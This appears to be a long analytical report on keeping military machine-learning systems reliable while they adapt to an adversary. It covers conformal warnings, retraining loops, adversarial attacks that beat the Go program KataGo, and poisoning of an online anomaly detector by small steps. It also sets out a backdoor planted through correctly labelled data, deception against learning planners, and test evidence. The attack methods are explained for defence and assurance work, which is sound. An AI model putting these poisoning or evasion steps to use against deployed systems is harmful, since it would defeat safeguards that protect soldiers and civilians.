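A system that quickly receives the correct answers can also adjust how readily it warns, which is a much smaller change than updating its model. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) gives a rule for this with a mathematical guarantee.

It builds on an older method, conformal inference. For each contact, the drone's model scores how badly each label fits the image, and the system keeps every label that scores below a cut-off. If only "military" remains, the drone reports a military vehicle. If both labels remain, it warns the operator that either could be right. The system sets the cut-off using past contacts whose true labels are known, choosing the level that would have kept the true label for a share 1 − α of them, or 90% if α is 0.1.

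This works as long as new contacts resemble the old ones. Once an enemy changes something, the true label may drop out far more often than one time in ten. Gibbs and Candès therefore replace the fixed α in the cut-off with a working value α(t), which the system corrects after every case:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t))

Here err(t) is 1 if the system dropped the true label and 0 if it kept it, and γ sets the size of the correction. With a target of 0.1 and γ = 0.05, an error lowers α(t) by 0.045 and a correct case raises it by 0.005. A lower α(t) loosens the cut-off, so the system keeps more labels and warns more often. Nine correct cases offset one error, so the error rate tends towards one in ten.

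Gibbs and Candès prove that after T cases

|average error − α| ≤ (max{α(1), 1 − α(1)} + γ) / (Tγ)

Starting from α(1) = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.95/(0.05T), or 19/T. This guarantees that the average error is within about 2 percentage points of the target after 1,000 labelled cases. After 50 cases it guarantees only 38 points, which permits an error rate of 48%. Gibbs and Candès used a smaller γ of 0.005 in their experiments, which makes the warnings steadier but weakens the bound to 181/T, so guaranteeing an average error within 2 points takes about 9,000 cases.

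The bound needs no assumption about the data, so it also holds against an enemy. It can hold because the system keeps every label when α(t) falls below zero, and then it can't be wrong. An attack may therefore leave the error rate at its target but make the drone's warnings of little use, because it warns about every vehicle it meets.

The guarantee also covers only the average error rate. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls it weaker than the ordinary conformal guarantee for this reason, and lists several later extensions. Suppose the drone handles 900 routine contacts with 81 errors, a rate of 9%. Under the rule, α(t) rises from 0.1 to 0.55 and the drone warns less often. When an attack begins, the drone can get the first 13 contacts wrong without a warning before α(t) drops below zero. If it makes 19 errors in the attack's 100 contacts, including those 13,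 its average over all 1,000 contacts is exactly the 10% target, even though its error rate rose from 9% to 19% during the attack and most of the attack's errors came at the start.

The rule also needs true labels. Gibbs and Candès tested it on stock-market volatility, including the 2008 crisis, and on county vote totals from the 2020 US election, and it stayed close to its 90% target where a fixed threshold didn't. Prices and vote counts are public, but analysts may not find out what a truck really was until days later, if ever. Gibbs and Candès leave delayed labels as an open problem. If analysts confirm each day's contacts overnight, the rule can't begin adjusting to a deception that starts at dawn until that night.

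The rule suits tracking better, because a system that predicts where an aircraft will be in ten seconds can check its prediction ten seconds later, unless the enemy is also falsifying the aircraft's position.

### Does repeated retraining settle?

If an army retrains its detector every week, the updates may get smaller until it no longer needs them. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes when this happens. In one of its examples, loan applicants respond to a bank's credit model by changing the features it uses to assess them. A model is stable if retraining it on the data that results from its use produces the same model.

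Retraining is sure to converge on a stable model, they prove, if

ε < γ/β

The sensitivity ε is how far the data move when the model changes by a given amount. γ describes how sharply the training loss, the measure of error that training minimises, curves upwards around its best point; it is not a step size here. β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is one half, ten rounds shrink the distance about a thousandfold. If it is 1 or more, the guarantee no longer holds, and Perdomo and colleagues construct cases in which retraining never settles.

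"Performative Prediction" simulates loan applicants who change their features in response to a lender's model. When features are easier to change, the applicants' data shift more with each new model, and repeated retraining is less likely to settle on a stable one. Retraining a military system to recognise a truck by its paint, which a crew can change in an afternoon, would likewise be less likely to settle than retraining it on the heat of the engine or the spacing of the axles. Engineers can therefore improve the chance of settling by favouring cues that are hard to fake.

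Perdomo and colleagues' simplest counterexample can be restated with trucks. Suppose the model is one number θ, the probability that a truck with a green tarpaulin is military. If θ is at least one half, the army takes the tarpaulins off its trucks, only civilian trucks still have them, and retraining moves θ to 0. The army then puts its tarpaulins back on, military trucks make up nearly all the covered ones, and retraining moves θ to about 1. This cycle repeats forever, and each new model is wrong as soon as it enters service, with a squared error of about 1. Leaving θ at one half, which amounts to ignoring tarpaulins, gives a squared error of 0.25.

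Old data can dampen such swings. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) prove in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that retraining with data from earlier rounds settles in a broader class of problems than retraining on the latest data alone. Their theorem doesn't cover a response as abrupt as the tarpaulins, but the same idea helps there. If engineers train on all previous rounds together, θ goes 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and approaches 1/2. However, with twenty rounds of old data, the first round that shows a lasting change in the enemy's behaviour gets less than 5% of the weight.

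An enemy need not meet Perdomo and colleagues' condition that small changes in the model provoke only small changes in the data. An army can respond to a small change by ordering every tarpaulin off on the same day. The condition also requires that the same model always provoke the same response, but an enemy who has captured a drone, bought new paint or replaced a general will respond to the same model differently than before. Their condition on the loss fails for deep neural networks, whose loss has many separate low points instead of one.

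Retraining against an enemy may not have to go on for ever. The condition guarantees convergence, but some cases may converge without it, for example if the enemy runs out of cheap disguises. There is little sign of this in the history of computer attacks, though. *Position* (2025), a paper on the security of machine-learning models, describes a cycle in which each defence counters a specific attack and a new attack then defeats it, because the attacker needs to find only one undefended route.

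### Go programs that retrained and lost again

The board game Go offers an unusually complete record of such a cycle. Players take turns placing stones and capture groups by surrounding them, and by 2022 the best programs were far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, the strongest open-source program. The opponent learned to get KataGo to form a ring of stones, then captured the ring because KataGo failed to recognise the danger. It won 97% of its games against KataGo, although amateurs could beat it. One of the researchers learned to use the same trick to beat KataGo without a computer's help.

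KataGo's developer began adding examples of the trick to the program's training in December 2022, and the original attack stopped working. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new attackers against the retrained program and other defences.

| Defence | Win rate of a newly trained attack | Search steps the defending program used per move |
|---|---|---|
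| None (2022) | 97% | 4,096 |
| Training on hand-built examples (December 2023) | 65% | 4,096 |
| More examples, including newer attacks (May 2024) | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 42% | 65,536 |
| A different type of neural network | 78% | 65,536 |

The attackers differed in their training and the defenders in their search, so the rows can't be ranked against each other. Retraining helped. After nine rounds of retraining, another new attack won 81% of games when the program searched 512 steps per move but only 4% when it searched 4,096. But retraining didn't teach the program to recognise the danger in general. All the attacks in the table exploit a ring of stones, with differences in size and shape that a human player would hardly notice. A different kind of attack, in which the December 2023 program needlessly gave away two stones, won 91% of games at 512 steps.

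Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. Finding an attack still took much less computing than training the program it targeted. The attack that won 42% of games used about a quarter as much, and the one that won 81% used less than 5%.

These attackers could query the program's network as often as they liked and play against it for the equivalent of hundreds of days on a graphics processor, while a truck crew gets only occasional glimpses of how a drone reacts. An enemy that captures a working drone comes closer to the Go attackers' position, because it may be able to show the detector thousands of pictures. In other respects Go favours the defender, because the rules never change, every legal move is known, and the program was already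 better than any human. A battlefield is more open-ended than Go, and Tseng and colleagues conclude that robustness will probably be harder to achieve in more open-ended settings.

One remedy they suggest is a defence that updates while the attacker is still searching for a weakness, instead of waiting for the finished attack. Attackers could then no longer train against a fixed defence, as all of these did. But the defence would also learn from moves that the attacker chooses, so the attacker could try to mislead it.

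## Can an enemy steer what the system learns?

If a system learns during an attack, the enemy can train it as well as fool it by controlling what it sees and how often. In *Intelligent Autonomous Things on the Battlefield* (2019), Kott and Stump of the US Army Research Laboratory expect battlefield machines to learn in real time from a few observations, some of them deliberately misleading. They note that in deep learning, each example normally changes a model only slightly. A machine that learns from only a few examples must give each one more weight, including the false ones.

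### Moving the idea of normal

The simplest system to train in this way is an anomaly detector that keeps updating its idea of normal. Suppose a system watches enemy patrol aircraft along a border. It remembers how close 100 past flights came, takes their average as its centre c, and raises an alarm when a new flight x is further from the centre than a set radius r:

alarm if |x − c| > r

If the centre is 60 kilometres and the radius is 10, a flight at 55 kilometres is normal and a flight at 20 kilometres sets off the alarm. The enemy wants to fly at 20 kilometres one day without setting it off.

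Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how much effort this takes. They assume the attacker knows the method and the stored data, and can add new points but can't alter old ones. In the first part of their analysis, the attacker also supplies every new point. The attacker does best by placing each point just inside the radius, on the side towards the goal. The detector accepts the point as normal and moves its centre a little towards it.

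If the detector has a memory of fixed length n, each new point pulls the centre 1/n of the way towards itself. The point is one radius away, so the centre moves by r/n, and after i points it has moved

D = i/n radii.

The flight at 20 kilometres is four radii from the centre, so the enemy has to move the centre by three radii. With n = 100, that takes 300 flights, or a month at ten flights a day. The first flight comes to 50 kilometres. Each flight shifts the centre by 100 metres, so the next can come 100 metres closer. By the end of the month, the detector's centre is at 30 kilometres, and it would treat a flight at the old distance of 60 kilometres as abnormal.

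If the detector instead remembers everything, each new point counts for less than the one before. Kloft and Laskov show that the centre then moves by at most ln(1 + i/n) radii, so the enemy needs at least

i = n(e^D − 1)

points. Starting from 100 stored flights, the first radius takes about 170 flights, the second about 470 and the third about 1,270. The total is roughly 1,900, or more than six months of flying. Six radii would take 600 flights against the fixed memory and about 40,000 against the growing one.

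The figure of r/n depends on how the detector removes stored points. It is exact if the detector removes a copy of its current average for each point it adds, and correct on average if it removes a stored point at random. Kloft and Laskov treat dropping the oldest point as essentially equivalent, but in the border example that rule gives only about 170 flights instead of 300, because the enemy's latest flights replace honest ones from around the old centre. Dropping the stored point most similar to the new one keeps the memory varied, but in their simulations the centre still moved in proportion to the number of points, and faster when each point had many features.

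They also tested the similarity rule on real web traffic, using a detector trained on 250 ordinary requests and one attack from each of 20 classes. The centre again moved roughly in step with the number of poisoned requests.

### Slow learning resists the enemy and the truth

A detector with a long memory seems harder for an enemy to steer, but it is also slower to learn about real changes. Suppose the enemy moves its squadron to another base, and its ordinary patrols now come five kilometres closer. The detector ought to adjust, because nobody is trying to deceive it.

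With a fixed memory of 100 flights, the detector makes 95% of its adjustment to a genuine change after about 300 flights. With a growing memory that starts at 100, it takes about 1,900. In each case, an attacker who supplies every point could move the centre by three radii in the same number of flights. More generally, in the time such an attacker could move the centre by D radii, a detector with either kind of memory makes a share 1 − e^(−D) of its adjustment to a genuine change. Lengthening the memory slows the attack and the adjustment by the same factor, so it delays the attack without helping the detector distinguish it from a genuine change.

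A detector that keeps every flight also adapts more slowly as its memory grows. Once it holds 10,000 flights, moving its center by three radii takes about 190,000 more, or 52 years at ten a day. The enemy would give up, but the detector would need just as long to learn about the new base. Kloft and Laskov argue more generally that remembering everything defeats the purpose of online learning.

### When honest data pull the centre back

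The attack becomes much harder if the enemy supplies only part of the data. Let ν be the enemy's share of new points, with the rest coming from honest sources that average out at the original centre. Each enemy point pushes the centre outwards by r/n. Each honest point pulls it back, and pulls harder the further it has moved. For a memory of fixed length, Kloft and Laskov prove that the expected displacement never exceeds

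ν/(1 − ν) radii,

however long the attack lasts. An enemy with 5% of the data can move the centre by about a twentieth of a radius. With half the data it can manage one radius, and to reach three it needs three-quarters of the data.

This proof assumes that the detector accepts every honest point, an assumption that Kloft and Laskov call artificial. As the centre moves, some honest points fall outside the radius. The detector rejects them, so they no longer pull the centre back, and the attack speeds up. To counter this, Kloft and Laskov limit false alarms. If the detector starts rejecting more than a share α of honest points, it restores a safe earlier state and stops learning for a while. With α = 1% and ν = 5%, the cap on the displacement rises only from 0.053 to 0.063 radii.

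This guarantee is strong for a web server, where thousands of ordinary visitors dilute one attacker's requests. It is much weaker on the border, where the enemy flies every patrol the system observes, so ν is 1, the cap disappears, and there are no honest flights to cause false alarms. The guarantee is more useful when a system learns mostly about things that neither side controls, such as civilian shipping or background radio noise. Even then, counting the false alarms requires knowing which rejected points were honest.

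### Poisoning a model that adapts in use

Some methods for adapting an image classifier in service work in a similar way, although a classifier has no single centre. Many image models contain layers that subtract the average of each feature, so that a darker day or a warmer camera makes less difference. A model can recalculate those averages from the latest images. This takes little more computing than classification alone, so even a small drone that couldn't retrain a model in flight could do it.

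Suppose the drone handles images in batches of 20, and that it labels an object a tank when a certain feature is above zero after the subtraction. One image shows a real tank with a value of 1.5, and the feature averages zero over that image and 14 others. The enemy controls what appears in the remaining five images, for instance by putting out panels that give the feature a value of 8. The batch average rises to 40/20 = 2. After subtraction the tank scores −0.5, and the drone no longer labels it a tank. The enemy has done nothing to the tank itself, and anyone who examined its image would find nothing wrong. (The numbers are invented, and a real model combines many features.)

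Smaller steps also help here. If the drone gives each new batch a weight of one-tenth and its old average nine-tenths, the same five images lower the tank's score by only 0.2. But the enemy can counter this by leaving the panels out for the next twenty batches, and smaller steps also make the drone slower to adjust when it flies out of a forest into snow.

Offline updates give people time to inspect the data, but an enemy can poison these updates too. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, warns that an adversary can manipulate the data used to retrain a system after it has entered service. It adds that an adversary can use camouflage and deception to poison training data without breaking into a computer.

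The data an enemy plants can be entirely accurate. Suppose an enemy arranges for civilian lorries near the front to carry a yellow band. The drone photographs 300 of them, analysts correctly label them civilian, and engineers retrain the detector. If no military truck in the archive has a yellow band, the detector may learn that the band means "civilian". The enemy then paints the band on its own military trucks. This is a backdoor, a cue planted in training that changes the model's output when it appears later. Checking the labels would not reveal the backdoor, because they are all correct.

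The National Academies consider it intractable to test a model against every possible trigger. Engineers can test the triggers they think of, for instance by editing a yellow band onto stored pictures of military trucks and checking whether the answers change. This takes little work and would have caught the trigger in this example, but it would miss a cue that nobody noticed in the pictures, such as a particular spacing between vehicles.

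### Habits that are bait

A system may also learn what an opponent tends to do and act on it. Suppose an enemy's supply column takes the northern road every night for three weeks. A planning system learns this pattern from entirely accurate observations and sends most of its drones north. The enemy then sends its main column along the southern road.

*Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2011) calls this the "get-taught-and-exploited" problem, a term from earlier work by Sandholm. It affects any method that assumes an opponent will keep behaving as before. *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games* (McCracken and Bowling, 2004) had warned that many such methods could do arbitrarily badly against an opponent they can't model. It proposed restricting a learner to strategies with a known limit on how much it can lose.

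Game theory gives "how much it can lose" an exact meaning in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. Each player has an equilibrium strategy that guarantees at least a certain average result, called the value of the game, whatever the opponent does. Any other strategy might win more against one opponent but could do worse than that value against another. In rock-paper-scissors, where the winner gains a point and the loser loses one, the value is 0. *Semi-restricted Rock, Paper, Scissors* notes that the only optimal strategy is to choose among the three moves at random with equal probability. A player who switches to paper because the opponent keeps choosing rock will win a point a round until the opponent switches to scissors, and then lose a point a round.

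Ganzfried and Sandholm explain that a learner allowed to risk whatever it has won so far can still lose on average, because its winnings may have been luck. Suppose a player chooses at random in the first of two rounds of rock-paper-scissors, which gives it a one-in-three chance of being a point ahead. If it is ahead, it risks the point by playing paper in the second round, and an enemy who knows this rule plays scissors. Otherwise, it chooses at random again. Its average result over the two rounds is −1/3 of a point, although it never risked more than it had won.

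Ganzfried and Sandholm concluded in 2011 that no player could exploit an opponent and still guarantee the value of the game, but they overturned that claim in *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2015). Jeary and Turrini explain the corrected idea in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023). It depends on gifts, which an opponent gives when it plays a strategy that does worse against one of the player's equilibrium strategies than another strategy would have. The player keeps a running balance, k, of its expected gains from the opponent's mistakes, leaving out the luck of its own random choices. It may then play any strategy whose worst-case expected loss in the next round is no more than k.

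Suppose the enemy in rock-paper-scissors has a fourth move that loses two points whatever the player chooses. (The payoffs are invented.) The player starts with k = 0 and must choose at random.

| Round | Player | Enemy | Expected gain | k afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random | Bad move | +2 | 2 |
| 2 | Paper | Rock | +1 | 3 |
| 3 | Paper | Scissors | −1 | 2 |
| 4 | Paper | Scissors | −1 | 1 |
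| 5 | Paper | Scissors | −1 | 0 |
| 6 | Random | Rock, paper or scissors | 0 | 0 |

The enemy's bad move in round 1 gives the player two points that had nothing to do with luck. The player can therefore risk playing paper, which loses one point at worst. If the enemy then springs its trap and the player keeps playing paper, the enemy only takes back the two points it gave away, and the player returns to the random strategy with an expected total of 0. If the enemy really did favour rock, the player would have gained a point every round from the second onwards.

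Without the bad move, the balance stays at zero. At k = 0 the player may use only the random strategy, against which rock, paper and scissors all have an expected gain of 0. An enemy who plays rock a thousand times in a row therefore loses nothing in expectation and adds nothing to the player's balance, so the player can see the habit but has no safe way to exploit it.

The northern road may be a similar case. If both roads are equally quick and safe, the enemy can easily use one for three weeks as a pretence. The habit is better evidence if the northern road takes ten hours longer and runs past a minefield, because the enemy would have to accept the delay and danger every night to keep up the pretence. A planner can therefore give more weight to conduct that would require a lot of time, effort or risk to fake.

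### Checking the response instead of the opponent

A system that waits for gifts may wait a long time, so another approach is to accept a small, fixed risk. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) describes a poker program that can depart from its equilibrium strategy as long as its worst-case loss stays within a set limit.

Their program counts how often the opponent takes each action in each kind of situation. It treats a frequency as a weakness only when the whole range of plausible values lies more than ten percentage points from equilibrium, and then assumes the smallest deviation that fits. It calculates a counter-strategy from this cautious model. Before playing that strategy, it calculates, without using the model, how much the best possible opponent could win against it. If that amount exceeds the budget, the program tries a milder version. A wrong model can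 therefore reduce the program's profit but can't push its expected loss past the budget, even if the opponent knows exactly what strategy it will play.

Li and Huang tested the program on Leduc hold'em, a very small form of poker, against 24 scripted opponents. It gained 6.2 times as much as a method that waits for strong evidence and then commits fully. That method never acted against the 12 opponents whose errors were small and spread out. A third method used the same model of the opponent but mixed in the full counter-strategy without the check. Its worst-case loss was 2.04 chips a hand, compared with 0.15 for the program. In 36,000 hands that Li and Huang audited across three games, the program never exceeded its budget by more than the stated tolerance.

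The program's weak point is how much evidence it needs. In the largest of the three games, short matches often ended before it could confirm any weakness. If an enemy column should use two roads equally but takes the northern one 70% of the time, ruling out a true rate below 60% takes about 80 independent observations, even with an ordinary 95% interval checked only once. Li and Huang's program needs more because it tests 30 frequencies repeatedly. An enemy that changes its routine every week may never provide enough observations.

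*Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) observes that most earlier methods achieved either safety against deceptive opponents or good results from an imperfect model, but rarely both. Jeary and Turrini address a different problem, which is that nobody can calculate an exact equilibrium in large games. They instead measure safety against the worst result of the player's existing strategy. A military version could use the approved, unchanging system as that baseline and require that learning never make the worst case worse, though somebody would still have to calculate the worst case.

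### Pretending to want something else

An enemy can also mislead a system about its aims. Suppose an army has one air-defence unit to divide between a fuel depot and a radar. Losing either costs the army 4 points. The enemy gains 1 for hitting the depot and 3 for hitting the radar, and nothing if the unit is there. The enemy can find out how the unit divides its time but not where it will be on a given day. (The values are invented.)

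If the army knew what the enemy wanted, it would guard the radar just under three-quarters of the time. The radar would still be a slightly better target than the depot, and attacking it would on average gain the enemy about 0.75 and lose the army about 1. If the army guarded the radar any more than that, the enemy would attack the depot instead, which would be unguarded most of the time.

The army doesn't know the enemy's values, so its planning system tries different ways of dividing protection between the two sites and records where the enemy strikes. When the system guards the radar 60% of the time, the enemy could expect to gain 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 by striking the radar, but it strikes the depot instead, for 1 × 0.6 = 0.6. The enemy keeps striking whichever site has less protection, as it would if it valued both equally. The system concludes that it does, and guards each site half the time.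 The enemy now strikes the radar for an expected gain of 1.5, twice what it would have had if the army had known its values, and the army's expected loss rises from 1 to 2.

The enemy lost 0.6 points by pretending in that early strike, and it gains an extra 0.75 from each later strike on the radar. More data of the same sort wouldn't have helped the system, because its conclusion fitted everything the enemy did. It would have needed information from another source, such as an intercepted order or an analyst's judgement that the enemy's planned air offensive makes the radar far more important.

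Guarding each site half the time holds the army's expected loss to 2 whatever the enemy wants, so this deception only took away the benefit of learning. If the enemy instead pretended to strongly prefer the depot until the unit spent 90% of its time there, the army's expected loss from a sudden strike on the radar would be 3.6. The expected loss can exceed 2 only if learning has moved the unit away from the even split, and a budget for worst-case losses would limit how far it moves.

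### Where the games differ from war

The guarantees for safe exploitation apply to games with known rules and payoffs, in which both players accept the same score. War differs from such games in several important ways.

In rock-paper-scissors, a system can easily keep a running total of the gifts it gets from an opponent's mistakes, because everyone can see that the bad move lost two points. In war, the enemy can fake a gift. Suppose a drone destroys what looks like a missile launcher worth millions, and the system records a large enemy mistake. If the launcher was a cheap inflatable, the system may then take risks that its real gains don't cover. It would be safer to count only gifts that analysts have confirmed on the ground, but few strikes allow such confirmation.

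The stakes also vary from one decision to the next. The enemy may lose very little by running empty lorries on the northern road for three weeks, while the one column on the southern road decides a battle. The safe rule can handle this if the system knows the stakes before each decision, because it then compares a large possible loss with a small balance and declines the bet. But an enemy will try to hide the stakes by making the decisive night look like all the others.

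The guarantees also concern averages. Li and Huang's budget limits the expected loss per hand, but the actual loss on any hand can be much worse. A poker program can play another thousand hands after a loss, while a ship that acts on a bad guess may not get another chance. McCracken and Bowling's own learning algorithm has a still weaker guarantee, because its proof of safety applies only when the game repeats forever, as Jeary and Turrini note.

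Finally, civilians belong to neither side, so the army's expected score can leave out harm to them. A strategy that is "safe" because it preserves that score could still teach a system to attack a kind of vehicle that the enemy has arranged for civilians to drive.

### Protecting the learning process

The most direct defence is to keep the enemy's share of the training data small. On the border, engineers could add three stored flights from the approved data for every new one. The enemy's share is then 25%, and by Kloft and Laskov's formula it can move the centre by at most a third of a radius, or about 3 kilometres instead of 30. But if the squadron really does move and its patrols come five kilometres closer, the centre will move only a quarter of that distance and then stop. Trusted data are most useful when they are also new, for example when soldiers drive captured trucks past the sensors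 under fresh camouflage. The engineers then know for certain what the pictures show, and the enemy didn't choose them.

A system could hold each observation for two weeks before learning from it, which would give analysts time to find out whether a launcher was inflatable or a column was empty. This delay does more harm when the enemy changes quickly. If the enemy adopts a new disguise every month, adding two weeks to a three-day update cuts the share of time the detector works from 90% to 43%. Delay therefore suits lessons about the enemy's habits and aims, which the enemy can feign, better than lessons about the weather or a worn sensor.

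Engineers need to limit how far the centre can move from an approved starting point as well as the size of each update, because a limit on each update alone would not stop the border attack, which consists of 300 small steps. If the centre may move by no more than half a radius, the detector will never learn to accept a flight closer than 45 kilometres, however patient the enemy is. A person then has to decide on any larger change. The cumulative-sum test can help to spot a slow drift, provided that its baseline stays fixed.

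Kloft and Laskov propose restoring an earlier state after suspicious learning. This is easy and quick, but an enemy who can trigger it may also exploit it. If the detector has just learned to recognise a new decoy, a burst of odd data could make it forget the decoy and stop learning for the hours when the enemy needs the decoy to work.

Human review works best when reviewers see the full history of what the system has learned. An officer who approves the border detector's update every evening sees ten flights and a centre that has moved by one kilometre, which looks harmless next to a radius of ten kilometres. Comparing each update with the originally approved version instead of yesterday's would show a shift of a full radius after ten days. Reviewers also need to ask who chose the examples, since the yellow-banded lorries would pass any check of individual labels. Kott and Stump suggest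 using different kinds of data to check what a model has learned, which helps unless the enemy has falsified all of them.

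## Why is a changing envelope harder to assure than a fixed one?

Assuring a system means giving good reasons to believe it will work acceptably in service. Engineers present these reasons in an assurance case, which consists of claims about the system, evidence such as test results, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claims. For the drone with the thermal camera, the claim might be that it mislabels fewer than one vehicle in 1,000. The evidence would be a record of test flights, and the argument would be that those flights resembled the missions to come. An enemy weakens that argument even if nobody alters the drone, and altering the drone weakens it further.

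### What 3,000 clean trials show

If a detector fails once in 1,000 trials on average, it has about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 independent trials without a failure (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Testers who see no failures in 3,000 trials can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. In general, n trials without a failure support an upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate at the same confidence.

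The calculation is valid only if the trials are independent. If the testers took 3,000 video frames from 30 passes over the same trucks, they have closer to 30 independent trials, which support a limit of only about 1 in 10. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a nuclear power plant's protection system to show that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic.

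Even 3,000 independent trials provide little evidence about how a system will perform against an opponent who looks for failures. The detector might fail whenever a truck's tarpaulin has a particular fold, which occurs in 1 random input in 100,000. The chance that 3,000 random trials all miss this flaw is 97% (0.99999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.97), and testers would need about 300,000 trials for a 95% chance of finding it. The original claim is still true, because the flaw adds only 1 in 100,000 to the failure rate in random use, but an enemy who discovers the fold can put it on every truck.

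A guided search can find failures far faster than random testing. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested simulated humanoid robots that had learned to stay standing. Random testing took a median of about 110,000 attempts to make one fall, while a guided search took 33. The search program was trained to identify risky starting postures using records from the robots' own training, when earlier versions fell more often. In a driving simulator, the same method cut the median from 1,000 attempts to 5.

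Testers can use this method too, and the training records give them an initial advantage, but the enemy can keep searching after testing ends.

### Why testers can't fill in the gaps

Test pilots fly an aircraft at only some speeds and heights, then interpolate to estimate its behaviour in between. This works because the behaviour mostly changes smoothly, and testers know from physics where to expect exceptions, such as near the speed of sound.

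The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* explains that comprehensive testing of a complex system is feasible only when testers can describe its performance envelope, which lets them interpolate between test points and extrapolate beyond them. Machine learning has no theory that would let them do this reliably. If the drone's detector works at 80 and 120 metres, it will probably work at 100, but nothing guarantees it.

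The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that a learned model may fail at scattered points within the tested range instead of along its edge. Standard statistical test plans assume that performance changes smoothly between test points, so they tend to make such models look more predictable than they are. The guidebook therefore advises testers to measure worst-case performance separately from average performance, using tests designed to find failures.

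An autonomous system can face too many combinations of conditions to test them all. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) lists weather, terrain, background traffic, threats and teammates among the conditions that can vary, and estimates that a system could easily encounter billions to trillions of combinations. Just twenty conditions with three settings each produce about 3.5 billion combinations, and 3,000 trials would cover less than one in a million of them.

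All of this applies to a system that never changes. The attack in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* exploited a frozen program and could still win when the program searched as many as ten million steps per move. But evidence about a frozen system can at least build up. If testers run 3,000 clean trials this year and 3,000 next year, they have 6,000 trials of the same system, and what they learn from any flaw they find stays true of it.

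### Evidence about an earlier system

Even a cautious change to the limits of use can weaken the evidence. If half of a drone's 3,000 clean trials took place over snow and a commander then bars flights over snow, only 1,500 trials cover the remaining conditions. Those trials support a maximum failure rate of 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 1,000. The testers can therefore prove less about the drone, even though it is probably safer than before.

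Trials run before a model changes do not test the new version. *In-Cell Learning*, a 2026 paper on language models that update themselves, identifies loss of certification as the main drawback of learning in service, ahead of computing time. The paper notes that every benchmark report, security review and integration test applies to one specific set of model weights. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), fresh data, a new tool or a change in the surrounding software can also invalidate old evidence, even without retraining.

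The new version may also be worse in unintended ways. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) notes that even benign updates can have severe side effects, most notably catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities as it learns new ones.

Throwing away all the old evidence would still be wasteful, because a retrained detector usually resembles its predecessor. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) calculate how much new evidence the old evidence can replace when a self-driving car moves from winter to summer conditions. In their example, an assessor is initially 80% sure that the car fails in at most 1 scenario in 10,000 in each season, and 90% sure that summer is no worse than winter. Many sets of detailed beliefs fit those two statements, and the method uses the least favourable one. Under that assumption, 1,000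 failure-free winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones, and further winter scenarios add progressively less.

The old evidence is useful only because the assessor believes the new conditions are probably no worse. For a change of season, records can support that belief. In the example, 14% of winter scenarios and 9% of summer ones are hazardous. For a military detector, the belief would also have to cover how the enemy responds to the new version, which cannot be learned from weather records. The calculation also assumes that the car's software stays the same, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software changes to later work.

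*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) treats thoroughly retraining a component much like moving a self-driving car to another country, because either can noticeably change the car's failure rate. It adds that the overall failure rate may stay roughly constant while the learning part changes, if separate safety systems that don't learn prevent most accidents. Such protection is more plausible against collisions than against targeting errors, because a simple sensor can stop a vehicle before it hits a wall, but no equally simple device can tell a bus from a troop carrier.

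Frequent updates also create more chances for a bad version to pass testing. Suppose an army updates its detector every week, and one update in five produces a version that fails once in 1,000 trials, just too often to be acceptable. 5% of those versions pass the 3,000-trial test, so one update in 100 is a bad version that passes. The chance of at least one such update in a year is about 41% (1 − 0.99⁵²), even if the army runs the full test every week, for a total of 156,000 trials.

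Regression tests mostly check conditions that testers already know about. They can show that the detector still recognises bare trucks in summer, but not whether the update has created another weakness like the folded tarpaulin. The Department of Defense's AI guidebook calls for regression tests of systems that keep learning to cover worst-case as well as average performance, which means searching for failures again after each change. Tseng and colleagues found KataGo's remaining weaknesses by training new attackers against the retrained program.

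### Testing what a system might become

After an offline update, testers can at least examine the new version, but when a system learns online, the version that will face the enemy doesn't exist yet at the time of testing.

The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook calls online learning "dynamic learning" and describes its problems as not yet widespread. Test results for such a system describe it only at the time of the test, so testers also have to evaluate how well it adapts. In the guidebook's example, a vehicle gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. The change may be barely perceptible, but testers would have to notice it, decide whether it was appropriate, and find out how the vehicle now behaves on other brown ground, such as a ploughed field. They would also have to consider that an enemy might have put the branches there.

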